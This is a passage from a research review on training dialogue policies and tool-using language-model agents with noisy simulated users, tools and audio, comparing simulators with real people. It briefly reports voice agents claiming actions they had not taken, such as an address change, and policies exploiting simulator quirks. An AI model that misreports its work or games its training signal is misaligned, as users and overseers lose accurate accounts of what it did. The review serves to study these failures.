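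In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison and added real users. They trained a neural network on 1,609 recorded restaurant dialogues to produce the user's side of a conversation as text, and compared it with the agenda-based simulator. The table gives success rates averaged over five policies per condition, each trained from a different random start.

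| Training | Tested on neural simulator | Tested on agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 45.5% | 99.5% |

Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator almost never failed on it, yet they failed in more than half of their dialogues with the neural one. Longer training on the neural simulator raised success there but lowered success on the agenda-based simulator from 97.3% to 94.0%, which suggests that these policies had begun to exploit peculiarities of the neural simulator.

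The random start also made a large difference. After 4,000 dialogues with the agenda-based simulator, the best of the five policies succeeded in 71.5% of its dialogues with the neural simulator, while the five averaged 45.5%. This spread shows why Lemon and Liu's comparison of single policies is hard to interpret.

For the human test, Kreyssig and colleagues chose two policies trained on each simulator: the one that did best when tested on the neural simulator and the one that did best when tested on the agenda-based simulator. Crowdworkers held 250 dialogues with each policy through a commercial speech recogniser.

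| Trained on | Selected for its score on | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Neural simulator | 91.8% |
| Neural simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Neural simulator | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 88.5% |

The policies trained on the neural simulator did better than the others by about 3 percentage points with people and by an average of 51 points on the neural simulator itself. Results on that simulator therefore put the two training methods in the right order but greatly overstated the difference. One policy succeeded in 71.5% of its dialogues on the neural simulator and 90% with people. In both pairs, the policy selected on the simulator it had not trained on did better with people. This fits Young and colleagues' advice to test on a different simulator, though each difference is only about four dialogues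 in 250.

A simulator can produce realistic conversations and still train poor policies. In their 2017 work on MovieBot, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues found that human evaluators could not tell their simulator's dialogues from real ones. But the evaluators judged finished conversations, and training can lead a policy into unusual situations where the simulator responds unlike a person.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of noise

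Casanueva and colleagues compared clean with noisy training but used no human callers, while Weisz and colleagues used human callers but trained every policy with noise. None of these experiments compared a mixture of error rates with a single rate. An experiment that could settle both questions would need three groups of policies, all tested on real users:

- **Clean:** the policy trains on correct input only.
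- **Fixed noise:** the policy trains at one error rate, equal to the average measured on real calls.
- **Varied noise:** the simulator draws a new error rate for each dialogue, with the same average as in the fixed group.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of training with errors, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of varying the error rate. The last two groups would need the same average error rate, because otherwise the varied group might do better only because it met more errors. All groups would need the same belief tracker, rewards, learning algorithm and number of training dialogues. Their policies would also need memory, so that the varied group could adjust to each call.

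The researchers should train several policies per group from different random starts and treat each policy, rather than each dialogue, as one observation of its training method. Before the human test, they should test each group's policies in the other groups' training conditions. If the policies trained with varied noise beat those trained on clean input when both are tested on clean input, as happened in the first row of Lemon and Liu's table, the clean-trained policies need more training before the comparison is fair.

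Researchers should assign callers to policies at random, test on both quiet and noisy lines, and report results separately for each type of line. A policy trained at a fixed noise level may do as well as one trained at varied levels when the error rate is near average. Any benefit of varying the noise should therefore appear mainly on unusually good or bad lines, and an overall average could hide it.

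The experiment would have to be larger than any of these human tests. It would need about 1,350 dialogues per group, or roughly 4,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 90% to 93% at the usual 5% significance level. Differences between training runs and separate comparisons for quiet and noisy lines would both raise that number.

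## Language-model agents trained on perturbed users and tools

A language-model agent can write to the user and also call tools, which are programs that, for example, look up an order or book a flight. Its dialogue policy faces more sources of noise than the policies of the older restaurant systems did. A user may misspell a word or leave out a detail, two tools may have almost the same name, and a booking service may return an error instead of a ticket. In 2026 several research groups added such disturbances to their training simulations for agents. The four training studies described here all used text, so they apply only indirectly to speech.

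### From misheard words to failed calls

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, sort disturbances by the part of a POMDP they change. They collect 22 types and link each to a bug report from real agent software or to published research.

| Group | Types | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The wording of the request or of a tool's description | "the" becomes "teh" |
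| Action | 6 | The list of available tools | A second tool has the right name but the wrong parameters |
| Reward | 6 | Names and descriptions that tell similar tools apart | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost |
| Transition | 6 | The result of the agent's first call | The service replies that it has received too many requests |

Zhou and colleagues classify misleading tool descriptions as reward perturbations because they mislead the agent about cost or speed, but the agent reads these descriptions, so they are strictly part of the observation. Their observation noise is also much gentler than speech recognition errors, which can turn Boston into Austin. They had a language model add two to four typos to each request and told it not to change any number, date, name or technical term, though an audit found at least one request with misspelt names.

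*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a method that disturbs whole conversations. Simulated users may be vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details. Tools may fail, or return results that are cut short, wrong or padded with unnecessary information. The user's underlying goal stays the same, so that the agent can still complete the task.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the closest of these disturbances to a poor telephone line. They replace each sentence of a simulated user's reply with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability, usually 0.2 or 0.4. Like a caller, the simulated user doesn't know which sentences were lost. However, the agent can see from the marker that something is missing, whereas a speech recogniser often drops words without any sign that they are missing.

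In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) changed the user's behaviour instead of corrupting the messages. They trained a language model to play users who, for example, withhold their criteria, gradually change what they want or refuse to answer a clarifying question.

### What each kind of noise costs

Zhou and colleagues started from 199 tasks, each a single request with a known correct tool call, and produced 3,522 disturbed versions. They tested 21 models, mostly open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each model's accuracy on the disturbed versions with its accuracy on the clean tasks. Observation noise lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Extra tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30 on average and misleading metadata by about 40.

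These averages combine types with very different effects. Three of the four observation types are paraphrases, which usually made little difference. Typos alone lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, and by as many as 13.1 for one model, even though they were supposed to leave names and numbers intact.

The figure for misleading metadata depends heavily on two of its six types, in which the correct tool has an abbreviated name and a decoy has the full one. OpenAI's o4-mini lost about 60 points on these two types and between 10 and 16 on the other four. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil and the agent calls `country_info.capital`, which was correct in the clean version but is now marked wrong because the correct tool is named `cou_info.cap`. The user expressed no preference for a cheaper or faster tool, so it's unclear whether a real user would consider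 this a failure.

The effects of runtime errors varied just as much. In these tests the agent's first call returns an error, and the agent earns credit only if it makes the correct call on its next turn. The model o4-mini lost 4 points when the result was malformed, 9 after a timeout, 61 when the service rejected its credentials and 64 when it had made too many requests. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless describe the differences between error types as small compared with those between models. If a service reports that a password has expired, telling the user may be more useful than repeating the call, so part of the 30-point drop may reflect sensible behaviour that the benchmark does not credit.

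Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the LoopTool family, the 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate on clean tasks than the 8-billion one, but it lost more points to misleading metadata (51 versus 43) and to runtime errors (40 versus 30). *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds user and tool noise to existing benchmarks, likewise found no strong correlation between general reasoning ability and robustness. The best agents available at the end of 2026 are far more capable than any of the 21 models, so the exact losses may not apply to them.

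Noise in the user's messages does more harm when it removes information than when it adds typos, because an agent can usually work out what "teh" means but cannot infer a missing order number. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with users whose replies always arrived complete. When they then masked each sentence with probability 0.4, success fell by 12.7 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, and by 10.9 points on ToolWOZ, where agents book restaurants, hotels and trains.

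### How the noise enters training

All four training studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each complete attempt is a rollout. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

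Zhou and colleagues changed only the training data. The existing ToolRL method had trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 4,000 clean examples. Their version, ToolRL-DR, replaced these with 3,905 disturbed examples, drawn evenly from the 16 types of observation, action and reward noise. A second version kept about half of the examples clean. Neither version included runtime errors, because a fixed example cannot respond to the agent's calls.

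NoisyAgent adds noise to at most half of the rollouts for each task, and calculates advantages separately for the clean and noisy ones. This matters because noise can make a task harder. For example, if half the rollouts are clean and succeed 60% of the time, and the noisy half succeed 20% of the time, then with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.6 for clean rollouts, 0.2 for noisy ones and 0.4 for both together.

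| Advantages calculated | Clean success | Clean failure | Noisy success | Noisy failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all rollouts together | +1.22 | −0.82 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| Separately for clean and noisy | +0.82 | −1.22 | +2.00 | −0.50 |

If clean and noisy rollouts share a single group, the clean ones have an average advantage of +0.41 and the noisy ones −0.41. Training would then tend to reinforce what the agent did without noise and discourage what it did with noise, even where the noise caused the difference. With separate groups, both averages are zero, and a rare success under noise gets a larger advantage than an ordinary success without it.

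The amount of noise depends on the gap between clean and noisy success rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{clean}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{noisy})$$

Training begins without noise. Whenever $\Delta$ falls below 0.05 for a type of noise, the algorithm makes that noise more severe or frequent and adds it to more rollouts. Unlike OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, this rule compares success with and without noise. However, $\Delta$ can also be small because the agent fails in both conditions. On VitaBench's travel tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 1.75% without noise, so $\Delta$ could not have reached 0.05. Chen, Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.

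Bao and colleagues trained agents with fixed masking probabilities of 0.2 or 0.4 and compared them with agents whose masking probability rotated among 0, 0.2 and 0.4 or rose gradually from 0 to 0.4. The rotating schedule is the simplest form of domain randomisation, and its average probability is 0.2, the same as the lower fixed setting.

To train an agent against a realistic user, Phan and colleagues built a simulator called MIMESIS. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict what people wrote next in recorded conversations. They then taught it to reason privately before answering, using a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for expressing 13 difficult behaviours naturally and at suitable moments. They kept MIMESIS fixed while training the agent.

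### Results on the kinds of noise used in training

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with GSPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, which they trained without noise. The table gives mean percentage scores over four runs, with GSPO first and NoisyAgent second. The first three domains come from τ²-Bench and the others from VitaBench. The noisy versions come from *AgentNoiseBench*.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B, noisy | Qwen3-8B, clean | Qwen3-32B, noisy | Qwen3-32B, clean |
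|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.80 → 36.40 | 46.49 → 47.59 | 37.72 → 43.20 | 58.55 → 60.31 |
| Airline | 32.50 → 38.00 | 37.50 → 40.00 | 39.00 → 46.00 | 46.50 → 49.50 |
| Telecom | 34.43 → 38.38 | 39.04 → 40.79 | 39.25 → 43.42 | 43.86 → 45.39 |
| Delivery | 16.00 → 21.50 | 21.25 → 22.25 | 23.75 → 28.75 | 27.25 → 29.00 |
| In-store services | 15.00 → 16.25 | 23.00 → 24.00 | 17.50 → 22.00 | 30.50 → 32.25 |
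| Travel | 2.75 → 4.75 | 4.50 → 5.00 | 7.50 → 9.50 | 9.00 → 9.75 |
| Average | 22.08 → 25.88 | 28.63 → 29.94 | 27.45 → 32.15 | 35.94 → 37.70 |

All 24 comparisons favour NoisyAgent, by an average of about 4 points with noise and 1.5 without. Individual figures are less certain. The airline scores are consistent with 50 tasks attempted four times each, so the rise from 39% to 46% would be 14 extra successes in 200 attempts. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

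Performance on clean tasks improved, although extra caution would normally reduce it. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest that noise makes the tasks harder and so teaches more general skills. This is plausible, but most of the gains on clean tasks are below 2 points, small enough that a different training run might not reproduce them.

They also removed parts of the method and retrained Qwen3-8B, testing it on the delivery tasks.

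| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some rollouts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |

In NoisyAgent, adding noise to every rollout produced a worse agent than training without noise, even on the noisy test. Most of the benefit came from mixing clean and noisy rollouts, while raising the difficulty gradually added only 1.5 points on the noisy test. ToolRL-DR disturbed every example without losing clean accuracy, scoring 64.3% compared with 63.8% for ToolRL. Each of its examples required only one decision, while NoisyAgent's tasks can take many turns. In long tasks with noise throughout, the agent may have succeeded too rarely to learn much.

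NoisyAgent also changed the agent's behaviour. On noisy retail tasks, the agent made 11.4 tool calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 for GSPO, and wrote about twice as much. It succeeded on 23 tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of these, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action, such as returning the customer's order. This comparison does not show whether GSPO without noise would have fixed the same problem.

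The test noise resembles the training noise too closely for these results to show transfer to new kinds of noise. Both consist of user noise and tool noise, and several of the same researchers built the method and the benchmark. Chen, Cai and colleagues do not report a test with one type of noise left out of training. The main text of their paper describes the training tasks as synthesised, but the appendix says they came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks behind the noisy tests. GPT-4.1 played every test user. It may also have played the training users, since the appendix names it in that role, although the main text names another model.

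Training on one kind of noise does not guarantee improvement on that kind. ToolRL-DR raised accuracy with misleading metadata from 18.8% to 31.2%. Six of its 16 types of training noise added extra tools, but the accuracy loss caused by such tools stayed at 14 to 15 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to tell the tools apart. One of the three 32-billion-parameter models lost nothing on these tests, which fits that explanation, but the other two lost 10 and 12 points.

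Bao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from training with masked sentences. The table gives their success rates for Qwen3.5-4B trained with GRPO.

| Masking in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

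On τ²-bench, training with masked replies lowered success by 7 to 9 points when replies were complete and did not raise it when they were masked. On ToolWOZ, training at a fixed 20% masking rate raised success with masked replies by 2.5 points, to 77.1%, but three training runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. The rotating schedule reached 77.8% in the same test. These two results come close to the comparison between fixed and varied noise that the older dialogue experiments lacked, but the 0.7-point difference is far too small to favour either.

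A likely reason is that masking seldom made a different action more rewarding. An agent that needs an order number has to ask for it whether or not it trained with masks. When a mask hid an identifier on τ²-bench, the agent trained on complete replies already asked for it 76% of the time, and when it asked, it recovered the identifier 94% of the time. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues warned agents in the prompt that replies might be incomplete. The agents then asked about five times as often after a masked reply, but their success rate changed by less than 2 points.

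To find out which questions help, the researchers took 150 partial conversations in which masking appeared to have hidden information the task needed, and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11 points. Asking the user to repeat only the affected message recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed an audit. Asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. The agents could ask questions but did not identify which missing details mattered.

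This result probably doesn't extend to substitution errors, which come without visible warning and did more harm than missing values in Li and colleagues' experiments. Agents can learn more from training with noise in such cases.

Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how the agent learns from each turn. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so a useful question gets no credit if the agent makes a mistake later. In their method, STAGPO, the agent first writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. The algorithm then finds turns in different rollouts with notes that describe the same situation, and rewards the turns that led to better outcomes.

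With 40% masking in both training and testing on ToolWOZ, STAGPO raised the success rate from 72.0% to 76.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion one. STAGPO agents trained on complete replies reached 72.9% and 80.8% in the same test, so training with masks added 3.9 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Better credit assignment helped whether or not the training contained noise.

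### Results on noise that was absent from training

ToolRL-DR's training data contained no runtime errors, so its results with them test transfer to an unmodelled shift. Zhou and colleagues report that, compared with ToolRL trained on clean examples, ToolRL-DR closed about 27% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy after an error. The comparison looks different when it includes the original model.

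| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| ToolRL, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| ToolRL-DR, all disturbed | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |
| ToolRL-DR, half disturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |

Training on clean examples widened the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy after an error by about 8 points, while training on disturbed examples barely changed it. Much of the reported transfer therefore comes from ToolRL-DR avoiding the damage that clean training caused. ToolRL-DR did raise accuracy after an error by about 4 points over the original model, but it raised clean accuracy by a similar amount. The version trained with half its examples clean did just as well, so more noise did not increase transfer.

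Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement over ToolRL to persistence. Across the six types of error, the agent gave up without making another call in about 240 cases, down from 380, while incorrect second calls rose from 428 to about 462. This supports their explanation, but persistence only helps if another attempt can succeed. When the timeout recurred on later attempts, up to three times, the clean-trained agent's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same test for ToolRL-DR. Repeating a call can also do harm in real use. A booking service may issue a ticket before the connection times out, and a second call could then buy another.

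The statistics also need caution. The 95% confidence interval for each gap is about ±7 points, so the intervals for ToolRL and ToolRL-DR overlap. A more sensitive paired comparison on the same cases found a significant difference (p < 0.001). But the 1,194 error cases come from only 199 tasks, and the intervals cover only the choice of test cases, not the variation between training runs, which was large in Bao and colleagues' experiments. The single-turn test also gives zero to an agent that asks the user a question, so it can't measure how well the agent decides whether to ask, which is the central choice of a dialogue policy.

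A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained one agent on observation and action noise only, and another on an equally large set that also included misleading metadata. They then tested both agents on misleading metadata.

| Training examples | Accuracy with misleading metadata |
|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% |
| Observation and action noise | 23.0% |
| Observation, action and metadata noise | 30.3% |

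The agent that had never trained on misleading metadata gained 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), compared with 11.5 points for the agent that had. Training on the right type of noise therefore helped much more than transfer from a related type, even though both types add a decoy tool with the same name as the correct one or a similar name.

Bao and colleagues tested agents on the same type of noise they were trained on, but in a different amount. STAGPO agents trained at 40% masking and tested at 20% reached 81.5% and 85.2% on ToolWOZ, compared with 74.3% and 80.5% for GRPO. As in Weisz and colleagues' tests, this is only weak evidence of robustness outside the training range, because the test was easier than the training condition and success rose for both methods when less of the conversation was missing.

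Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which neither agent had trained in. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with every user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. The two training users differ in realism, variety and difficulty, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of each, so a simpler simulator with equally varied behaviour might have worked as well.

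Adding feedback from the simulator raised the average to 31.1. After each agent response, a language model read the simulated user's private reasoning and next message, then wrote a short note on how to improve the response. Training then gave more weight to words to which the agent would have assigned a higher probability if it had seen the note. The trained agent works without these notes.

All nine test users were language models, so the results show transfer between simulators, not to people. Kreyssig and colleagues found that a 51-point advantage on a simulator shrank to 3 points with human callers. Phan and colleagues cite a fixed agent based on GPT-5.5 that completed 63.6% of tasks with real users but 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. A 3-point difference between agents is small compared with the error that the choice of simulated user can introduce.

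## How simulated users and audio differ from real ones

Varying a simulator helps only if the variation covers what real users do and how real calls sound, so a designer needs to know how far the simulator is from real conditions and in which direction. Several studies from 2026 measured the difference by giving the same tasks to people and to simulated users, or by running the same tasks in text and in speech.

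### People and language models playing the same customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model normally plays that role. Three people attempted each task. The same agent, built on GPT-5.2, served both these people and 31 language-model simulators.

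The researchers summarise each simulator's resemblance to people in a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + E}{6}$$

The first four terms compare communication style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each term averages the scores for several specific behaviours. If a behaviour has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

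$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 47.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, across tasks grouped into five levels of difficulty. The last term, $E$, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

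The index was 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of people with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at 62.1.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
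| Polite turns | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per turn | 2.6 | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
| Turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B: 10.6% |
| Turns that change strategy | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else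 the agent could do.

These differences mostly make the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It completed fewer with the four simulators specially trained to act like users, including UserLM-8B. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' poor instruction-following, since a simulated user that forgets part of the request can make a good agent fail.

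The success rates depend on an automatic check of the final database, which often disagreed with the participants. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were also acting from a written brief, and people with a real parcel to return may be more persistent or less patient.

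### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index compares averages, so it can miss differences in how much users vary. If 29% of turns are very short, every user may write a few short turns, or some users may write almost nothing else. A simulator with identical users could match the average in either case, but a policy would need to treat users who write mostly short turns differently.

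Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole range of real and simulated user behaviour in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and AI assistants, and gave these goals to 24 simulators. A language model then described how each real or simulated user made requests, responded, gave context and wrote, without mentioning the topic. The researchers converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

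If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it rises both when the simulator misses common behaviour and when it invents rare behaviour.

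| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B, chosen at random | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the closest simulators agreed with real users far less than real users agreed with each other. For every simulator, a simple classifier told real descriptions from simulated ones at least 90.9% of the time. UserLM-8B came closest to real users on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so its result may be inflated.

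The researchers also identified which behaviours caused the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks. The model reproduced iterative problem-solving well, including asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors, but it did not reproduce terse, transactional or commanding users. It also added enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells that real users rarely produce.

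Choosing randomly between two simulators for each conversation is a form of domain randomisation. The best pair in the table closed about 9% of the remaining gap on coding, and the best pair on writing closed about 3%. Mixing two simulators always gives a smaller divergence than the average of their separate divergences, but it beats the better simulator only if their errors differ enough. Pairing gemma-4-31B with the similar but less realistic Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the divergence on coding from 0.297 for gemma alone to 0.346. Many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, so a result that holds across several of them is weaker evidence than if they behaved differently. The same applies to the nine simulated users that Phan and colleagues used to test their agents.

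The two studies' results differ for some simulators. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate users' states of mind, had the lowest User-Sim Index on τ-bench but was nearly as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. A coding conversation is more open-ended than a τ-bench one, in which the customer has to follow a detailed brief. Designers therefore need to check a simulator on their own task, even if it closely resembles real users on another.

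Models trained on real users' messages tend to wander from their instructions, while models that follow instructions well tend to write like assistants. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 to follow instructions and write like a real user. Its reward combines coverage of the user's goal with the output of a small classifier trained to distinguish the simulator's messages from real ones. With a fixed classifier, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to get its messages classified as real by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

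In tests of user simulators, a conversation counted as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended the conversation properly, avoided errors such as copying its instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0, the best simulator of late 2026, met this fairly lenient standard in only 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading commercial model, passed as human in only 10.2% of its conversations.

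### The same tasks in text and in speech

*τ-Voice* converts 278 customer-service tasks from text to speech and compares three speech-to-speech models: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio and xAI's grok-voice-agent. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while the voice models completed 31% to 51% with clear speech and 26% to 38% with accents, noise and realistic interruptions.

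Most of the drop from 85% occurs before any noise is added, and much of it probably comes from using different models. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which a voice agent cannot do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, which does not reason this way, completed 54% in text, close to the best voice model with clear speech. Only the comparison between clear and realistic speech uses the same models in both conditions.

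The researchers also added each disturbance separately on the 114 retail tasks. Turn-taking here includes interruptions by the caller, coughs, short acknowledgements such as "mm-hmm", and remarks to someone else.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Background noise and poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
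| Turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise, which older dialogue simulators mainly varied, did the least harm on average. Turn-taking lowered the OpenAI and Google models' scores by 14 and 11 points respectively. OpenAI's model correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, acknowledgements and asides. Corrupting the caller's words in training would not prepare a policy for this, or for a television in the room. xAI's model did better with all the disturbances together than with accents alone. That is hard to explain except as chance or an unexpected interaction, so the effects of separate disturbances cannot simply be added up.

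Two raters examined 91 failed conversations and traced most failures to the agent. Agents often misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, so they could not identify the caller or do anything else. They also often made logical errors, and some reported actions they had not taken, such as a change of address.

Newer voice models have scored somewhat higher. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 52.1% across the benchmark's three domains, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 37.7%.

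*EVA-Bench* varies accent and noise in calls to airlines and to company HR and IT departments. It tested seven agents with a separate speech recogniser, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids. For the agents with a separate recogniser, a French accent and coffee-shop noise each lowered task completion by an average of 10 percentage points. The accent caused no significant loss of accuracy in the speech-to-speech models. This seems to conflict with *τ-Voice*, where xAI's agent scored 18 points lower with accented voices, but that benchmark used several accents and gave each voice its own speaking style, so accent may not have caused the whole loss.

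Among the seven agents with a separate recogniser, accuracy on names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. With so few agents, other differences between them could explain some of the correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that errors in slot values do the most damage.

*VAmoS Part Deux* found that background television did far more harm than street noise. Café chatter fell in between, with 27.4% of calls completed. Background sound did more harm the more it resembled speech addressed to the agent.

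All three benchmarks use synthetic callers. For *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 98 people reading 351 computer tasks aloud, with five recordings per task. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.8% of the tasks from written instructions and 55.4% to 58.9% from speech, depending on the recogniser. The loss of 3 to 6 points is probably a lower limit for ordinary use, since people read prepared scripts and the agent received a single instruction. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses recordings of human speech with pauses, fillers, false starts and mid-sentence corrections. An agent can book the wrong city when a caller says "Boston, no, Austin", even if the recogniser gets every word right.

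Tests with artificial audio can be both easier and harder than real calls. Callers in *τ-Voice* have perfect memory and more patience than real users, but some of its calls combine an accent, traffic noise, lost audio and repeated interruptions. According to *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), it is untested whether scores from *τ-Voice* and *EVA-Bench* generalise beyond each benchmark's own tasks, acoustic conditions and interactions.

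### More variation around the wrong centre

If simulated users differ from real ones in a consistent direction, adding random variation is an inefficient way to cover real behaviour. Suppose real callers answer questions in 1 to 5 words, while a simulator produces answers of 10 to 20 words. Widening the simulator's range by five words at each end gives 5 to 25 words, which overlaps with the real range only at five words.

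Widening the simulator's range of answer lengths from 10–20 words to 1–29 covers every real length. But only 5 of the 29 lengths (17%) are realistic, while 9 (31%) are longer than anything the original simulator produced. The policy now gets some practice with short answers, but more with implausibly long ones.

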